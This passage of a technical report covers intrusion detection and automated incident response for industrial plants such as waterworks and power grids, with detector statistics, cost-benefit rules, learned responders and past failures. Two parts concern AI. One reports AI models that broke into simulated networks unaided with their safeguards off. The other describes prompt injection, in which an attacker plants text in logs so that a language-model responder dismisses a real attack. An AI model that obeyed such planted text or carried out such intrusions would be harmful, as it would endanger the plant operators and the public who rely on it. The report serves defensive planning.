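Researchers also often use the test attacks to choose the alarm threshold. Zhou and colleagues tried every possible threshold and reported the one with the best F1 score, which they describe as established practice. A utility can't do this, because it has no labelled attacks on its own plant. *PhaseNet++* (2026) uses a stricter and fairer test. It gives no credit for unflagged parts of an attack, and sets its threshold in advance at a level that 1% of validation scores exceed. But at one check a minute, a 1% false positive rate would still mean about 14 minutes of false alarms a day.

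Detectors that learn from examples of attacks depend even more on data that utilities lack. In the gas pipeline tests by Wolsing, Wagner and colleagues, one such detector had a recall of 0.987 after training on about 48,000 attack samples, but about 0.44 after training on 5,000.

### Different attacks, different winners

A single score for a whole dataset also hides large differences between attacks. *Poster: Towards Selecting Threat Appropriate Industrial Intrusion Detection Systems* (Lenz, Weidmann and Henze, RWTH Aachen University, September 2026) compared four detectors on recordings from a water distribution testbed. It scored them with a form of recall adapted to attacks that last for some time, where 1 is perfect.

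| Detector | What it monitors | All attacks | Denial of service | Manipulation of view | Loss of view |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| InterArrivalTime | Timing of network messages | 0.20 | 0.87 | 0.64 | 0.12 |
| Kitsune | Several features of network traffic | 0.07 | 0.64 | 0.32 | 0.09 |
| OneClassSVM | State of the physical process | 0.37 | 0.32 | 0.53 | 0.32 |
| GeCo | Relationships within the physical process | 0.62 | 0.55 | 0.71 | 0.77 |

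GeCo scored best overall, but the timing detector was much better at detecting denial of service, in which an attacker floods the network with messages. A buyer who looked only at the overall scores would reject the detector best suited to that attack. Lenz and colleagues suggest that utilities share reports of current attacks and choose detectors to match, though switching to a specialized detector could leave a plant exposed to other attacks. The comparison covers only three attack scenarios, and recall does not measure how many false alarms each detector raised.

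The timing detector could also raise false alarms on a radio link. *On the Challenges of Holistic Intrusion Detection in ICS* (2026) simulated good and poor wireless channels. Messages arrived about 46 milliseconds apart on both, but the standard deviation was 0.37 milliseconds on the good channel and 1.47 on the poor one. A detector trained in good conditions may flag this extra variation as an attack, so a utility that communicates with its water towers by radio should test for such false alarms.

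### Alarms in working plants

Measurements from working plants are scarce. The closest thing to a field report comes from the French electricity company EDF, where a detector called TAMIS checks the next day's production forecasts for thermal and hydroelectric plants. It looks for bad data and operating irregularities, not cyberattacks.

*From Benchmarks to Production* (Vautier, Caron and colleagues, 2026) reports that the main difficulty at EDF before it introduced TAMIS was the volume of alarms. TAMIS ranks the anomalies and emails experts a short daily report with only the most abnormal ones. The experts said this let them work through the alarms more efficiently. Most of the remaining false positives came from conditions unlike the training data. The paper doesn't give the number of alarms before and after the change, so the size of the improvement is unknown.

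Ranking alarms limits the workload but doesn't make the detector more accurate. If staff have time for ten alarms a day, they don't see the eleventh, even if it is the real attack. A daily email would also be far too slow for an attack that could overflow a tank in 100 minutes.

Another approach is to decide how many false alarms staff can handle, then measure how many attacks a detector catches within that limit. Blakely did this in the tests on recordings from the sodium facility. With one check every 30 seconds, a false positive rate of 1% means about 29 false alarms a day, and 0.1% means about three.

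At three false alarms a day, the best of the older statistical detectors caught seven of the nine kinds of disturbance perfectly. The neural detectors never flagged more than 12% of the disturbed readings of any kind. Every detector missed replayed recordings of normal operation. The facility ran steadily almost all the time, and Blakely expects neural detectors to do better in a plant that often starts up, shuts down or changes mode.

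The limit has to cover the whole plant, because false alarms add up across sensors. If each of s sensors has a false alarm probability p and the sensors err independently, the probability of at least one false alarm is 1 − (1 − p)^s. For 20 sensors at 5% each, that probability is 64%. Engineers can make each sensor's limit stricter to compensate, but *A Multivariate Statistical Framework for Detection, Classification and Pre-localization of Anomalies* (2025) warns that this can make detection much less sensitive. It recommends a single statistic that accounts for how the sensors normally vary together, so engineers can set one false alarm rate for the whole network.

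### Requiring several detectors to agree

In theory, requiring two detectors to agree would remove nearly all false alarms. If each had a false positive rate of 0.0068 and their errors were independent, both would raise a false alarm at once in only about 24 minutes a year. Both would raise an alarm in 81% of attack minutes, or about 49 of the 60, so two thirds of their joint alarms would be real.

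Real detectors' errors are correlated because the detectors often read the same sensors and the same unusual conditions can confuse all of them. *What Streaming Anomaly Detection Finds (and Misses) in Industrial Time Series* (2026) found that some false alarms recurred across most of its models. One of them coincided with high river flow and a spring tide, which together make clogging likely. Staff may have acted in time to prevent an emergency reactor shutdown, in which case the alarm was arguably not false.

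Wolsing, Kus and colleagues (2023), in *One IDS is not Enough!*, used eight detectors and SWaT's 36 attacks to measure the effect of agreement between detectors. They counted each continuous alarm once and called it false if it did not overlap with an attack. They repeated the test after adjusting the timing of four detectors' alarms, for example by ignoring very short ones.

| Detectors that must agree | Attacks found | False alarms | Attacks found after adjustment | False alarms after adjustment |
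|---|---|---|---|---|
| Any one | 33 | 160 | 32 | 40 |
| At least two | 30 | 68 | 29 | 15 |
| At least three | 26 | 60 | 25 | 7 |
| At least half | 17 | 34 | 16 | 6 |
| All eight | 4 | 0 | 4 | 0 |

Requiring two detectors to agree was worthwhile, since it removed more than half the false alarms and missed three more attacks. Under stricter rules, the number of attacks detected fell quickly. A simple range check, which raises an alarm when a reading leaves its usual limits, found 23 attacks on its own with nine false alarms. Before the adjustment, it found more attacks and raised fewer false alarms than the "at least half" rule. A utility should check that its combination of detectors outperforms the best one alone.

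The adjusted results look much better, but Wolsing and colleagues designed the adjustments after studying the detectors' alarms on the same recordings. The seven false alarms also came from recordings that cover only a few days. In another test, which is closer to what a utility would have to do, they trained combining rules on WADI and applied them to SWaT. The rule that found the most attacks caught 27, with 18 false alarms.

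Combining detectors works best when they measure different things. One of Blakely's detectors looks for rapid changes, so it was even less likely to flag a sensor stuck at a false value than a normal one. A detector that compares levels separated the same stuck readings from normal ones perfectly. A system that required both detectors to agree would have missed the attack, but one that accepted an alarm from either would have caught it.

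### Waiting for repeated alarms

A detector can also wait for several alarms in a row before it alerts anyone. Suppose it checks once a minute and needs three consecutive alarms. If each check independently raises an alarm with probability p, the average wait for an alert is (1 − p³) / ((1 − p)·p³) minutes.

| Situation | Chance of an alarm at each check | Average wait for one alarm | Average wait for three in a row |
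|---|---|---|---|
| Obvious attack | 0.9 | 1.1 minutes | 3.7 minutes |
| Subtle attack | 0.3 | 3.3 minutes | 51 minutes |
| No attack | 0.0068 | 2.5 hours | 6 years |

The delay barely matters for an obvious attack on a water tank. If the water is rising by 10 millimetres a minute, it rises about 26 millimetres during the extra wait. In the subtle attack it rises nearly half a metre, which may be all the room left in the tank. For a relay on a power grid, even one extra minute is far too long.

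The six-year figure in the last row is much too optimistic, because false alarms cluster in practice. A delayed valve reading may set off an alarm at every check until it updates, so waiting removes only brief false alarms.

Brief alarms were the main problem with one of the detectors that Wolsing and colleagues tested. Ignoring alarms of ten seconds or less cut its false alarms from 217 to 10, but also cut the number of attacks it detected from 30 to 13. They suspect that some of the lost detections were false alarms that happened to occur during an attack. If so, the original count of 30 overstated the detector's ability to find attacks.

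### Checking against physical models

Detectors that check physical rules can have very low false alarm rates because a healthy plant has to follow those rules. Researchers ran such detectors at a 2017 event where teams attacked the SWaT testbed. *Assessing the Effectiveness of Attack Detection at a Hackfest* (2018) reports that the detectors had raised no false alarms during the plant's normal operation since the event, but adds that incomplete or badly tuned rules could still cause some. Testbed staff also know their equipment unusually well, and an ordinary utility may update its rules less accurately when it replaces a pump.

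Writing the rules by hand takes expert time. GeCo, the best overall detector in the Aachen comparison, instead derives its models from past plant data. *GeCos Replacing Experts* reports that it performs as well as rules written by experts. Staff can also understand its models, which should help them decide whether to act on an alarm.

But physical checks miss many attacks. Suppose the waterworks checks each alarm against a separate level sensor, which confirms half of the true alarm minutes and 1% of the false ones. That leaves 27 true minutes and about 36 false ones. Precision rises from 1.5% to 43%, but half of the true alarm minutes are lost. The waterworks can avoid discarding them by investigating the confirmed alarms first and keeping the others for a slower review.

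## How does an automated system decide how to respond to a threat?

In OT, people usually decide how to respond to an alarm, even after a second sensor has confirmed it. The main argument for giving that decision to software is that attackers may now move faster than the people on duty.

### The case for speed

The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) builds simulated networks, called cyber ranges, to test how well advanced AI models can break into them. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026), published on 1 December, reports that two OpenAI models compromised its hardest range without human help in every completed run. An older model, GPT-5.6 Sol, failed every time. Nobody had planted a way into the range, so the models had to find their own. According to Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026), GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 of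 its runs, and the fastest took 5 hours 18 minutes and about $50 of computing.

The test conditions favoured the attacker. AISI had switched off the models' cyber safeguards, no security team was watching the network, and a setup error gave GPT-6.2 Astra a head start. AISI wrote that its earlier ranges also lacked defensive tools and did not penalise models for setting off alerts.

*OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra Cracks the UK's Toughest Cyber Test in Five Hours* (Faisal, 2026) describes Zero Energy as the IT network of a fictional commercial research company, so despite its name it is not a power network. Cooling Tower, AISI's simulated industrial control system, is closer to a waterworks. *Claude Mythos Solves 32-Step AISI Hack In 6 Of 10 Attempts* reports that a version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview solved Cooling Tower in 3 of 10 tries earlier in 2026, after every previous model had failed.

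Nobody was defending Zero Energy, so the result doesn't show whether a human defender would be too slow. Five hours is plenty of time for a technician on call to respond, provided the alarm reaches them. But if a waterworks has nobody on duty from 6 p.m. to 7 a.m., the same attacker has thirteen hours.

Attackers are already using such tools. CISA's *Defending Against Malicious Use of Agentic Offensive Frameworks* (2026), an alert of 30 November, describes software in which language-model agents carry out stages of an intrusion. CISA has responded to many incidents involving these frameworks, some at critical infrastructure organisations. It says the frameworks let attackers try more organisations, and more routes into each one, in less time, but do not change attackers' tactics or the vulnerabilities they target. Martin (2026) reports in *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven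 attacks* that Britain's NCSC has also seen a "marked rise" in AI-assisted attacks since September but no new kinds of weakness.

Ampyx Cyber's *AI Attacks on OT*, by the industrial security consultant Patrick Miller, collects figures on the pace of attacks. One group tried to sign in to the Microsoft 365 accounts of more than 2,250 organisations at 2,900 attempts a minute. In several cases it gained privileged access to cloud systems less than three hours after first contact. Miller also cites a Reuters survey of 16 incident response, technology and insurance firms, most of which saw breach counts rise by 30% to 100% in October. A small utility that relies on outside specialists may therefore have to wait for them.

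These figures come mostly from office and cloud systems. In a plant, the time that matters most is between the first usable alarm and the physical damage. An intruder who holds a water tank's inlet valve open may need 100 minutes to make the tank overflow, which is long enough for a technician to drive there, but a power grid can fail in seconds.

### From an alert to a shutdown

An automated system has more choices than doing nothing or stopping the plant. The table lists six responses, roughly from mild to severe.

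| Response | At the waterworks | Cost if the alarm is false |
|---|---|---|
| Alert | Phone the operator on duty | A few minutes of attention |
| Block one connection | Cut the pump vendor's remote link | The vendor cannot work on the pumps until staff restore the link |
| Isolate a segment | Disconnect the water tower from the control room | Operators can't see the tank, though its PLC keeps filling it |
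| Reset a computer | Restart a SCADA screen and change its passwords | Operators lose that screen for a few minutes |
| Reset a process | Restart the PLC with its approved program | Nothing controls the valve during the restart |
| Shut down | Stop the pumps | The town lives on stored water |

The order of priority depends on the plant. Losing one of four screens matters less than losing the ability to monitor a water tower, but losing the only screen may matter more.

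A more severe response also isn't necessarily more effective. Restarting the PLC removes a program that an intruder has altered, but the intruder can return if the route they used is still open. Cutting the vendor's link closes one route but doesn't stop an intruder who came in through the office. The system therefore needs to estimate where the intruder is as well as how likely an attack is.

*One does not simply defend agentically*, a September 2026 post by Dave Chismon, the NCSC's chief technology officer for architecture, offers a way to sort such actions by the risk of automating them. Martin (2026) reports in *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders* that the criteria are an action's reach, impact, criticality, predictability and reversibility. Cutting the vendor's link looks low-risk on all five, since it affects one connection, leaves the water flowing and takes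 a minute to undo. Restarting a PLC also has a narrow reach, but the device fills the tank, and a twenty-year-old one may not restart properly.

### When a response is worth its cost

Let p be the probability that an alarm is real, L the loss that a response would avert, and C the cost of the response. If the system does nothing, the expected loss is p·L. If it responds, it pays C whether or not the alarm is real. Responding is therefore worthwhile when

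p·L > C, or equivalently p > C/L.

Suppose a successful attack on the waterworks would do 1,000 units of harm, tripping the whole plant would do 100, and cutting the vendor's link for an evening would do 1. Cutting the link is worthwhile if the probability of a real attack is above 0.1%, and tripping the plant is worthwhile if it is above 10%. If only 1.5% of a detector's alarms are real, the expected harm from an attack after an alarm is 15 units, which justifies cutting the link but not tripping the plant.

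This version of the rule assumes that every response prevents the whole loss. If a response prevents only a share e of the loss, its expected benefit is p·e·L − C, and the system should choose the response with the largest benefit. The table assumes that cutting the link prevents 60% of the loss, isolating a segment (at a cost of 10) prevents 90%, and tripping the plant prevents all of it.

| Chance that the alarm is real | Cut the vendor's link | Isolate a segment | Trip the plant |
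|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5% | 8 | 3.5 | −85 |
| 10% | 59 | 80 | 0 |
| 50% | 299 | 440 | 400 |
| 95% | 569 | 845 | 850 |

With these numbers, cutting the link is best up to a probability of 3%, isolating the segment is best from 3% to 90%, and tripping the plant is best only above 90%. The simple rule allowed a trip above 10%. Shutting down a plant requires much stronger evidence when a segment can be isolated, because isolation already averts most of the loss.

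The probability must also be measured per decision, whereas the 1.5% figure is a share of alarm minutes. If each false alarm lasts ten minutes and the year's one attack sets off a single long alarm, the system makes about 358 decisions a year, and only one concerns a real attack. Cutting the link every time costs 358 and averts 600, which is still worthwhile. Isolating the segment every time costs 3,580 and averts only 900, so the table's small positive value for isolation at 1.5% is misleading.

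The system can also wait while an operator reads a gauge that shows whether the attack is real. Acting at once causes a loss of C. If the attack is real, waiting causes an extra loss of D and the operator then acts anyway, so the expected loss from waiting is p·(D + C), where p is the probability that the attack is real. Suppose an alarm is 50% likely to be real and a trip causes a loss of 100. If the delay adds a loss of 50, the average loss from waiting is 75, so waiting is better. If the delay adds 1,000, as it might on a grid, the average loss from waiting is 550, so acting at once is better.

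A faster response is worth its drawbacks when damage builds up quickly compared with the time a check takes. This is often the case for a power grid but seldom for a water tank, although it can be for a tank at night if the check takes until morning.

Few operators know C and L precisely, and a wrong trip can cost far more than the average one. The rule is still useful because many decisions do not depend on exact values. In the first example, cutting the vendor's link would still be worthwhile even if the estimate of L were ten times too high.

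### Rules and learned strategies

The oldest way to automate the response is for experts to write rules in advance. A rule might block any computer that sends a write command to the PLC without being on an approved list. *Learning Intrusion Response Strategies for OT Systems* (Le and Stadler, 2026), a study from the KTH Royal Institute of Technology, describes earlier systems that use such rules to change firewall settings or redirect network traffic. Engineers can read and test these rules, but someone has to update them as the plant changes. A rule written for one sign of attack also does not help the system weigh several weak signs together.

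Reinforcement learning replaces written rules with trial and error. A program plays the defender in a simulated plant thousands of times, receives a penalty for each bad outcome and each response, and gradually shifts towards choices that lower the total. Designers still have to use their judgement, but to set the penalties instead of writing rules.

Much of the earlier work on learned responders for OT assumed that the defender could see what the attacker was doing, which a real defender can't. Le and Stadler instead used a partially observable Markov decision process (POMDP), a mathematical model of repeated decisions in which the decision-maker sees only indirect signs of the system's true state.

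### The KTH experiment

The KTH network resembles a small waterworks. Three supervisory computers (two operator screens and an engineering workstation) monitor and control two PLCs, each of which runs a water tank. The attacker starts with a foothold in the office network and wants to tamper with the tanks.

To reach a tank, the attacker has to discover a supervisory computer, scan it, gain access and then inspect it to learn how it controls the PLCs. An attempt to gain access can fail and have to be repeated. The defender cannot see any of these steps. Every 30 seconds it receives six packet counts, which cover the traffic between the subnets, between each supervisory computer and the office, and between each PLC and the supervisory computers. Ordinary work also generates traffic, so a high count does not necessarily indicate an attack.

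In each 30-second period the defender can watch, reset one supervisory computer, reset one tank's process, or reset everything. A reset restarts the component and changes its network address and login credentials, which throws the attacker out. The defender tries to keep the total of these costs as low as possible:

| State or action | Cost |
|---|---|
| Computer undiscovered, or discovered but not yet scanned | 0 |
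| Computer scanned | 0.2 per period |
| Computer under the attacker's control | 1.5 per period |
| Computer inspected for ways to control the PLCs | 3.5 per period |
| Tank working normally | 0 |
| Tank corrupted | 10 per period |
| Reset one computer | 2 |
| Reset one tank's process | 3 |
| Reset everything | 12 |

Leaving a tank corrupted for five minutes carries a penalty of 100, while resetting it carries a penalty of 3. A defender facing these penalties should reset the tank even if there is only a 4% chance that it would otherwise stay corrupted that long. The rising penalties for the computers also give the defender a reason to act before the attacker reaches a tank.

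The defender needs a running estimate, called a belief, of the hidden state. Suppose the estimated chance that the attacker controls the workstation is 10%, and the defender then sees a burst of traffic that is four times as likely if the attacker is in control. Bayes' rule raises the probability to 0.4/(0.4 + 0.9), or about 31%. But the full model has 7,500 possible states, and updating all their probabilities in every period takes too much computation.

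Le and Stadler tried two ways around this, both based on proximal policy optimisation (PPO), a standard learning algorithm that improves a strategy in small steps. k-Obs-PPO chooses an action directly from the latest one or four sets of packet counts, without using a belief. BF-PPO keeps 500 guesses about the state of the whole network and updates them as new packet counts arrive. If a tank is corrupted in 150 of the 500 guesses, the estimated probability that it is corrupted is 30%. BF-PPO then chooses an action from the separate probabilities for each computer, each tank and the attacker's last move.

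Because nobody can train such a defender by attacking a working plant, Le and Stadler built a replica of the network from software containers, with real PLC software and the Modbus protocol. They recorded 40,000 periods (about 14 days) of traffic under attack and used the recordings to build a much faster simulator. One training run covers five million periods, almost five years of plant time, and the strategies converged in about an hour on a laptop processor.

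The defenders were trained and tested against three types of attacker. An opportunistic attacker takes the shortest path to a tank. An explorative one first gathers information about the network. An adaptive one avoids components that the defender has recently reset and looks for another path.

BF-PPO had the lowest costs of the proposed methods against all three attackers, both in the simulator and on the replica. Its costs came close to those of an idealised defender that could see everything the attacker did. k-Obs-PPO tended to do worse with four sets of packet counts than with one. BF-PPO did somewhat worse on the replica than in the simulator, as Le and Stadler expected, because the simulator is an approximation. Each result on the replica comes from 20 trials of 50 minutes.

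In the simulator, BF-PPO also consistently beat a simple defender that resets a component when the component's expected cost for the current period passes a threshold based on the reset cost. This is close to the p·L > C rule, but L covers only the next 30 seconds. If the threshold equals the reset cost, the simple defender does not reset a computer even when the attacker certainly controls it, because the expected cost of 1.5 is less than the reset cost of 2. The learned defender does better, no doubt partly because it accounts for what the attacker will do next. In the simple rule, L should likewise include the whole loss that would follow.

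### What the experiment leaves out

Le and Stadler state that their work "currently does not consider operational safety". Their model treats a tank as either normal or corrupted and does not include its water level, so the cost table assigns 3 to resetting the tank's process whether the tank is half full or about to run dry. The full reset restarts both PLCs and all three supervisory computers at once, which a waterworks might never want during the morning peak. The model also treats every action as immediate, so it leaves out the minutes without a working controller.

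The experiment may also make the defender too quick to act. Every trial includes an attacker who already has a foothold in the office network. A real waterworks might see one attack a year, and a defender trained only on networks under attack would probably mistake ordinary bursts of traffic for signs of an intruder. Researchers could test this by running the defender for several weeks on a network with no attacker and counting the resets.

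The least disruptive response available to the defender is a reset. The defender cannot call an operator or block a connection, which are the responses that a weak alarm most often justifies, though adding them would be easy in principle. Le and Stadler plan to include safety constraints and to test their approach on an industrial testbed with a partner company.

### Adding safety limits to a learned responder

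Raising the penalty for dangerous actions can make a learned responder safer. For example, resetting a PLC while its tank is low could carry a penalty of 50 instead of 3. But the responder weighs penalties against each other, so it would still reset the PLC whenever it estimated that doing so would avoid more than 50 in other penalties.

Safety-constrained reinforcement learning sets a separate limit instead. If J is the ordinary total cost and K is the number of minutes that the tank spends below its minimum level, the responder minimises the average of J while keeping the average of K below a small number d. It can't exceed this limit even if doing so would stop more attacks. However, a limit on the average allows a rare disaster. A responder that leaves the town without water for ten hours once in 10,000 trials has an average K of only 0.06 minutes.

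A stricter method, often called shielding, puts a fixed check between the responder and the plant. If the responder proposes resetting the PLC, the check blocks the reset when the water is below 2.6 metres or the other PLC is already restarting. Engineers can test this check without understanding how the responder learned. But if the attacker has falsified the level reading, the check may allow a reset when the tank is nearly empty, so it should use a separate sensor.

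For a waterworks, shielding seems better for preventing events that must never happen, while an average limit suits nuisances such as repeated loss of a screen. Neither method makes the responder better at recognising attacks.

### Language models as responders

A language model can take on the same job with far less preparation. It receives an alarm along with logs, a network plan and perhaps the maintenance diary, queries other software for more information, and proposes or carries out a response. Le and Stadler list language models among the methods researchers have tried for intrusion response in IT, but not among those tried for OT.

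The main reason to use a language model is that it can take context into account. The KTH defender's only input is six packet counts. If the diary records that a contractor is replacing a pump today, a language model could infer that the strange traffic is probably from the contractor's laptop. This could remove many false alarms that packet counts alone could not explain. The model can also give reasons in words that an operator can check, although these may not be the reasons that determined its answer.

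A language model's ability to read free text is also its main weakness, because attackers can write some of the text in logs, such as a device name or the username in a failed login, and use it for prompt injection. A planted line about scheduled maintenance may cause the model to dismiss a real attack. The model may also take seconds or minutes to analyze an incident, which is acceptable for a water tank but far too slow for a protective relay.

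A language model that writes its own commands is also harder to test because it has no short list of possible actions. The KTH defender has only seven, so engineers can run it through millions of simulated periods and count every reset. An operator can restrict the language model to a fixed menu of actions and put each choice through the same kind of check used for a learned responder. A hijacked model could then take only the actions on the menu.

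The December 2025 guidance from CISA and its partners advises against using language models for safety decisions in OT. That warning clearly applies to restarting a PLC, but usually not to cutting a vendor's link.

### What a product can do unattended

How much a commercial product can do without a person depends first on how the operator connects it. Many OT monitoring products receive a copy of the network traffic from a switch, as the detector in the KTH network does, so they can raise an alarm but cannot block anything. For a product to act, the operator must give it permission to change a firewall or a switch.

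A vendor may advertise "autonomous response" that a particular plant has never switched on. Before buying, an operator should find out which actions the product takes by default, whether staff can enable them one at a time, and whether a block expires by itself. A block on the vendor's link that ends after an hour limits the disruption from a false alarm even if nobody notices it.

According to Le and Stadler, established guidelines for operational technology (OT) security recommend monitoring, resetting computers and isolating segments, but largely leave human operators to decide how to respond. This gives vendors little encouragement to automate the decision.

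### The dispute over automation

Futurescot reports that the NCSC and the British government's science and technology department plan to use frontier AI nationally to identify and respond to cyber risks. The NCSC argues that such AI is accelerating attacks and could shift the balance in the attackers' favour. Constantin (2026) reports in *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* that, after the Zero Energy results, the NCSC said organisations must reassess their resilience now. If attacks keep growing in number and speed, a utility that insists on having a person handle each one will respond to some too late.

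Chismon, who works for the same agency, thinks that defenders cannot yet use AI as freely as attackers do. An attacker's program gets a clear signal because a break-in either works or fails, but it is often unclear whether a defender's program has stopped an attack or whether there was one. Attackers also lose little when an attack fails, while a wrong defensive action disrupts the live system it was supposed to protect. Chismon concludes that a person has to weigh each action and take responsibility for it. He adds that some board members would regard a botched defence that knocks out their IT as hardly better than a successful attack.

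The argument is strong for severe actions and weaker for mild ones. Cutting a vendor's link needlessly a few hundred times may be acceptable if it stops one serious attack, even if the software never identifies which cut mattered. Chismon accepts part of this and recommends starting with low-risk uses, such as having AI summarise threat reports for analysts. Woollacott (2026), in *NCSC talks up agents for cyber defense*, likewise reports that defenders should first identify the lowest-risk actions to automate. The disagreement is over which of the more severe responses to automate, and how soon.

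In its November alert, CISA tells organisations to name people who may carry out containment actions that the organisation has already approved and tested. Finding someone with the authority to act is often the slow part of a response, and advance approval removes that delay without handing the decision to software. It does not help if the named person cannot be reached.

Miller of Ampyx Cyber argues that control systems can't be patched at the speed of an attack, and that owners should concentrate on how much of their equipment is reachable from the internet. He cites a count of 134,000 exposed industrial hosts. For example, if the waterworks turns on the vendor's link only for scheduled maintenance, it needs no detector to decide when to cut the link, and an attacker's speed makes no difference while the link is off.

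## What happens when the automated response is wrong?

A waterworks can mistakenly cut its pump vendor's link a few hundred times a year with little harm. Mistakenly restarting a PLC, or ten at once, is a much bigger problem. False alarms cause some wrong responses, but a response can also work exactly as intended and still make things worse.

### Four ways a response does harm

| How the response does harm | Example at the waterworks |
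|---|---|
| It acts on a false alarm | A faulty level sensor leads the system to stop the pumps |
| It is right locally but harms the wider system | Several pumping stations shut down to protect their motors from overload, and each shutdown puts more load on the stations still running |
| It is right about the attack but unsafe in the plant's present condition | The system restarts a hijacked PLC while the tank is nearly empty |
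| An attacker provokes it | An intruder sets off alarms on purpose so that the system keeps disconnecting the water tower |

A more accurate detector would raise fewer false alarms, but it would not help the overloaded pumping stations or the town with the empty tank.

The incidents below involve conventional automation, which follows fixed rules. They show how a wrong automatic action spreads and the harm it causes, but not how often an AI system would take one.

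### The flight plan that stopped British air traffic

On 28 August 2023, one valid flight plan from Los Angeles to Paris shut down the system that processes flight plans for UK airspace. An independent panel reconstructed the failure in the *Independent Review of NATS (En Route) Plc's Flight Planning System Failure* (2024), commissioned by Britain's Civil Aviation Authority.

The software had to find the point where the aircraft would leave UK airspace. It rejected two candidates because they were missing from the airline's original plan, then accepted a third with the code DVL. On the route out of Britain, that code meant Deauville in France, but in the original plan it meant Devil's Lake in North Dakota. As a result, the software placed the aircraft's exit from UK airspace long before its entry.

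The software treated the plan as corrupt and disconnected itself to keep bad data from reaching air traffic controllers. A backup system running the same software took over, received the same plan and disconnected too. Both systems were down within about 20 seconds.

Staff then had to enter flight data by hand, at about 60 plans an hour instead of the usual 800 or so at busy times. By early afternoon, controllers were allowing only 30 restricted departures an hour into UK airspace. The failure, which began with one misread code, affected more than 700,000 people and probably cost between £75 million and £100 million. It led to no reported safety incidents, so the shutdown protected aircraft.

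The system could not set aside a single troublesome plan. Its operator, NATS, argued that the software could not tell whether one plan or many were affected, so stopping was the safest choice. The manufacturer said that the system must not lose a plan, because later messages may amend it. These are reasonable arguments for stopping the primary system, but weaker ones for sending the same plan to the backup. The manufacturer agreed with hindsight that the design should have kept the plan from reaching the backup.

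Restarting did not help either. The plan stayed at the front of a queue, so each time engineers reconnected the system, it received the plan and shut down again. The cycle lasted about four hours, until the manufacturer's engineers worked out how to remove the plan.

The failure did not involve AI, but its lesson about backups also applies to AI systems. A second copy of a model protects against a broken server but does little against an input that the model misreads. The software had successfully processed more than 15 million plans before it failed, so a good record is weak evidence that a system will handle rare inputs. How a learned model would have handled the same plan is unknown. It might have given controllers a plausible but wrong route, which could have been more dangerous than a shutdown.

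### A software update and a nuclear reactor

On 7 March 2008, Unit 2 of the Hatch nuclear plant in Georgia shut down automatically after an engineer updated a computer on the plant's business network. Krebs (2008), in *Cyber Incident Blamed for Nuclear Power Plant Shutdown*, reported that the new software synchronised data with a control system, so restarting the computer reset the data on both. According to the article, safety systems wrongly registered the missing data as a drop in cooling water and shut down the reactor, which stayed offline for 48 hours.

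The plant's notice to the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), filed the same afternoon, describes a real loss of water, not the false alarm in this account. The NRC's *Event Notification Report for March 10, 2008* (2008) records that the reactor lost its feedwater, which replaces water boiled into steam. The water level fell to about 60 inches below the instrument's zero mark, some 90 inches above the top of the fuel. The reactor had already shut down by then, and emergency pumps restored the level.

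Both accounts can be true if the reset caused the control system to cut off the feedwater. In that case, the cutoff was the wrong automatic action, and the shutdown was the correct response to a real emergency. The notice is better evidence for the water level. It did not establish the cause, which was still under investigation, but the company later confirmed to Krebs that software was involved.

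A second level sensor would not have prevented this shutdown, because it would have correctly shown that the water was low. Separate sensors have to check the data behind every important automatic action, including routine control. A one-way connection would have helped more, because it would have stopped the business computer from resetting anything in the plant. The company physically removed the network connections between the affected machines.

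The shutdown also carried some risk. The flow from one emergency cooling system oscillated until operators took manual control. Joe Weiss, a control system consultant, told Krebs that every automatic shutdown tests the safety systems and that buying replacement power costs about $1 million a day. The case provides no evidence about an AI model's judgement, but an AI server that can write to a control system could pass on bad data in the same way.

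### Right for the generator, wrong for the grid

Excessive voltage caused the blackout in Spain and Portugal on 28 April 2025. The *Expert Panel Final Report* (2026) from ENTSO-E, the association of European transmission operators, calls it the first blackout of its kind on the European power system.

High voltage can damage equipment, so power plants have protection that disconnects them when the voltage exceeds a limit. Many Spanish plants were helping to keep voltage down by absorbing reactive power, the part of the power in an alternating current that flows back and forth without delivering energy. When a plant disconnected, it stopped absorbing reactive power, so the voltage rose further and pushed other plants over their limits.

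| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| 12:32:57 | 355 MW of generation disconnects near Granada |
| 12:33:16 | 727 MW disconnects near Badajoz |
| 12:33:17 | 928 MW disconnects across several provinces |
| 12:33:19 | Spain and Portugal start to fall out of step with the rest of Europe |
| 12:33:21 | The alternating-current lines to France and Morocco are disconnected |

The collapse took 24 seconds from the first of these disconnections to the loss of the lines. More than 50 million people lost electricity, some for up to 16 hours, according to Power Magazine's *Anatomy of a Blackout*.

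Some plants disconnected when they should not have, because their protection was set to trip below the voltage they were required to withstand, or without the delay that lets a brief spike pass. Correct settings would have slowed the cascade, but might not have stopped it. ENTSO-E's panel found no single root cause, and also blamed conventional plants that controlled voltage poorly and renewable plants that did not adjust to voltage changes at all.

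In the Iberian blackout, the grid's last automatic defence was load shedding, which disconnects customers when there is too little generation to supply them. It worked as designed but could not stop the collapse, because the problem was a voltage surge. Disconnecting customers leaves lines lightly loaded, which tends to raise voltage, and the trade publication Enlit reports the Spanish government's view that load shedding may have made the surge worse. Before the collapse, operators had also followed a standard procedure to calm oscillations on the grid. The procedure calmed the oscillations, but the UK Energy Research Centre's *Reflections From the Iberian Blackout* (2026) notes that it aggravated the high voltage.

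The blackout involved fixed settings and written procedures, so it is not evidence that AI would do worse. An AI system with data from the whole grid might do better. But testing an automated response at one plant does not show what happens when neighbouring plants respond too. If every plant trains its own AI system on its own data, each system may learn to protect its plant at the expense of the grid.

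### Detection that comes too late

A response can also fail because an attack has already used up the time or space the response needs. Abbas, Wang and Xu (2026), in *RISK*, built a tool that searches for such cases. They call a plant "too late to recover" if, by the time the alarm sounds, its recovery procedure can no longer return it safely to normal operation. An attacker can cause this without avoiding detection or disabling any defence.

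Recovery can be infeasible, meaning it can't work in time, or unsafe, meaning it causes another hazard before it finishes. One of the testbeds has a water tank that holds 100 units, with an alarm at 90. In one scenario, the level had reached 96 by the time recovery began. The inlet valve took about 3 seconds to close, and the water was rising by 1.5 units a second. The level reached 100.5 and the tank overflowed, even though the alarm and the response had both worked correctly.

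Recovery is possible in this example only if

r·τ < H − h,

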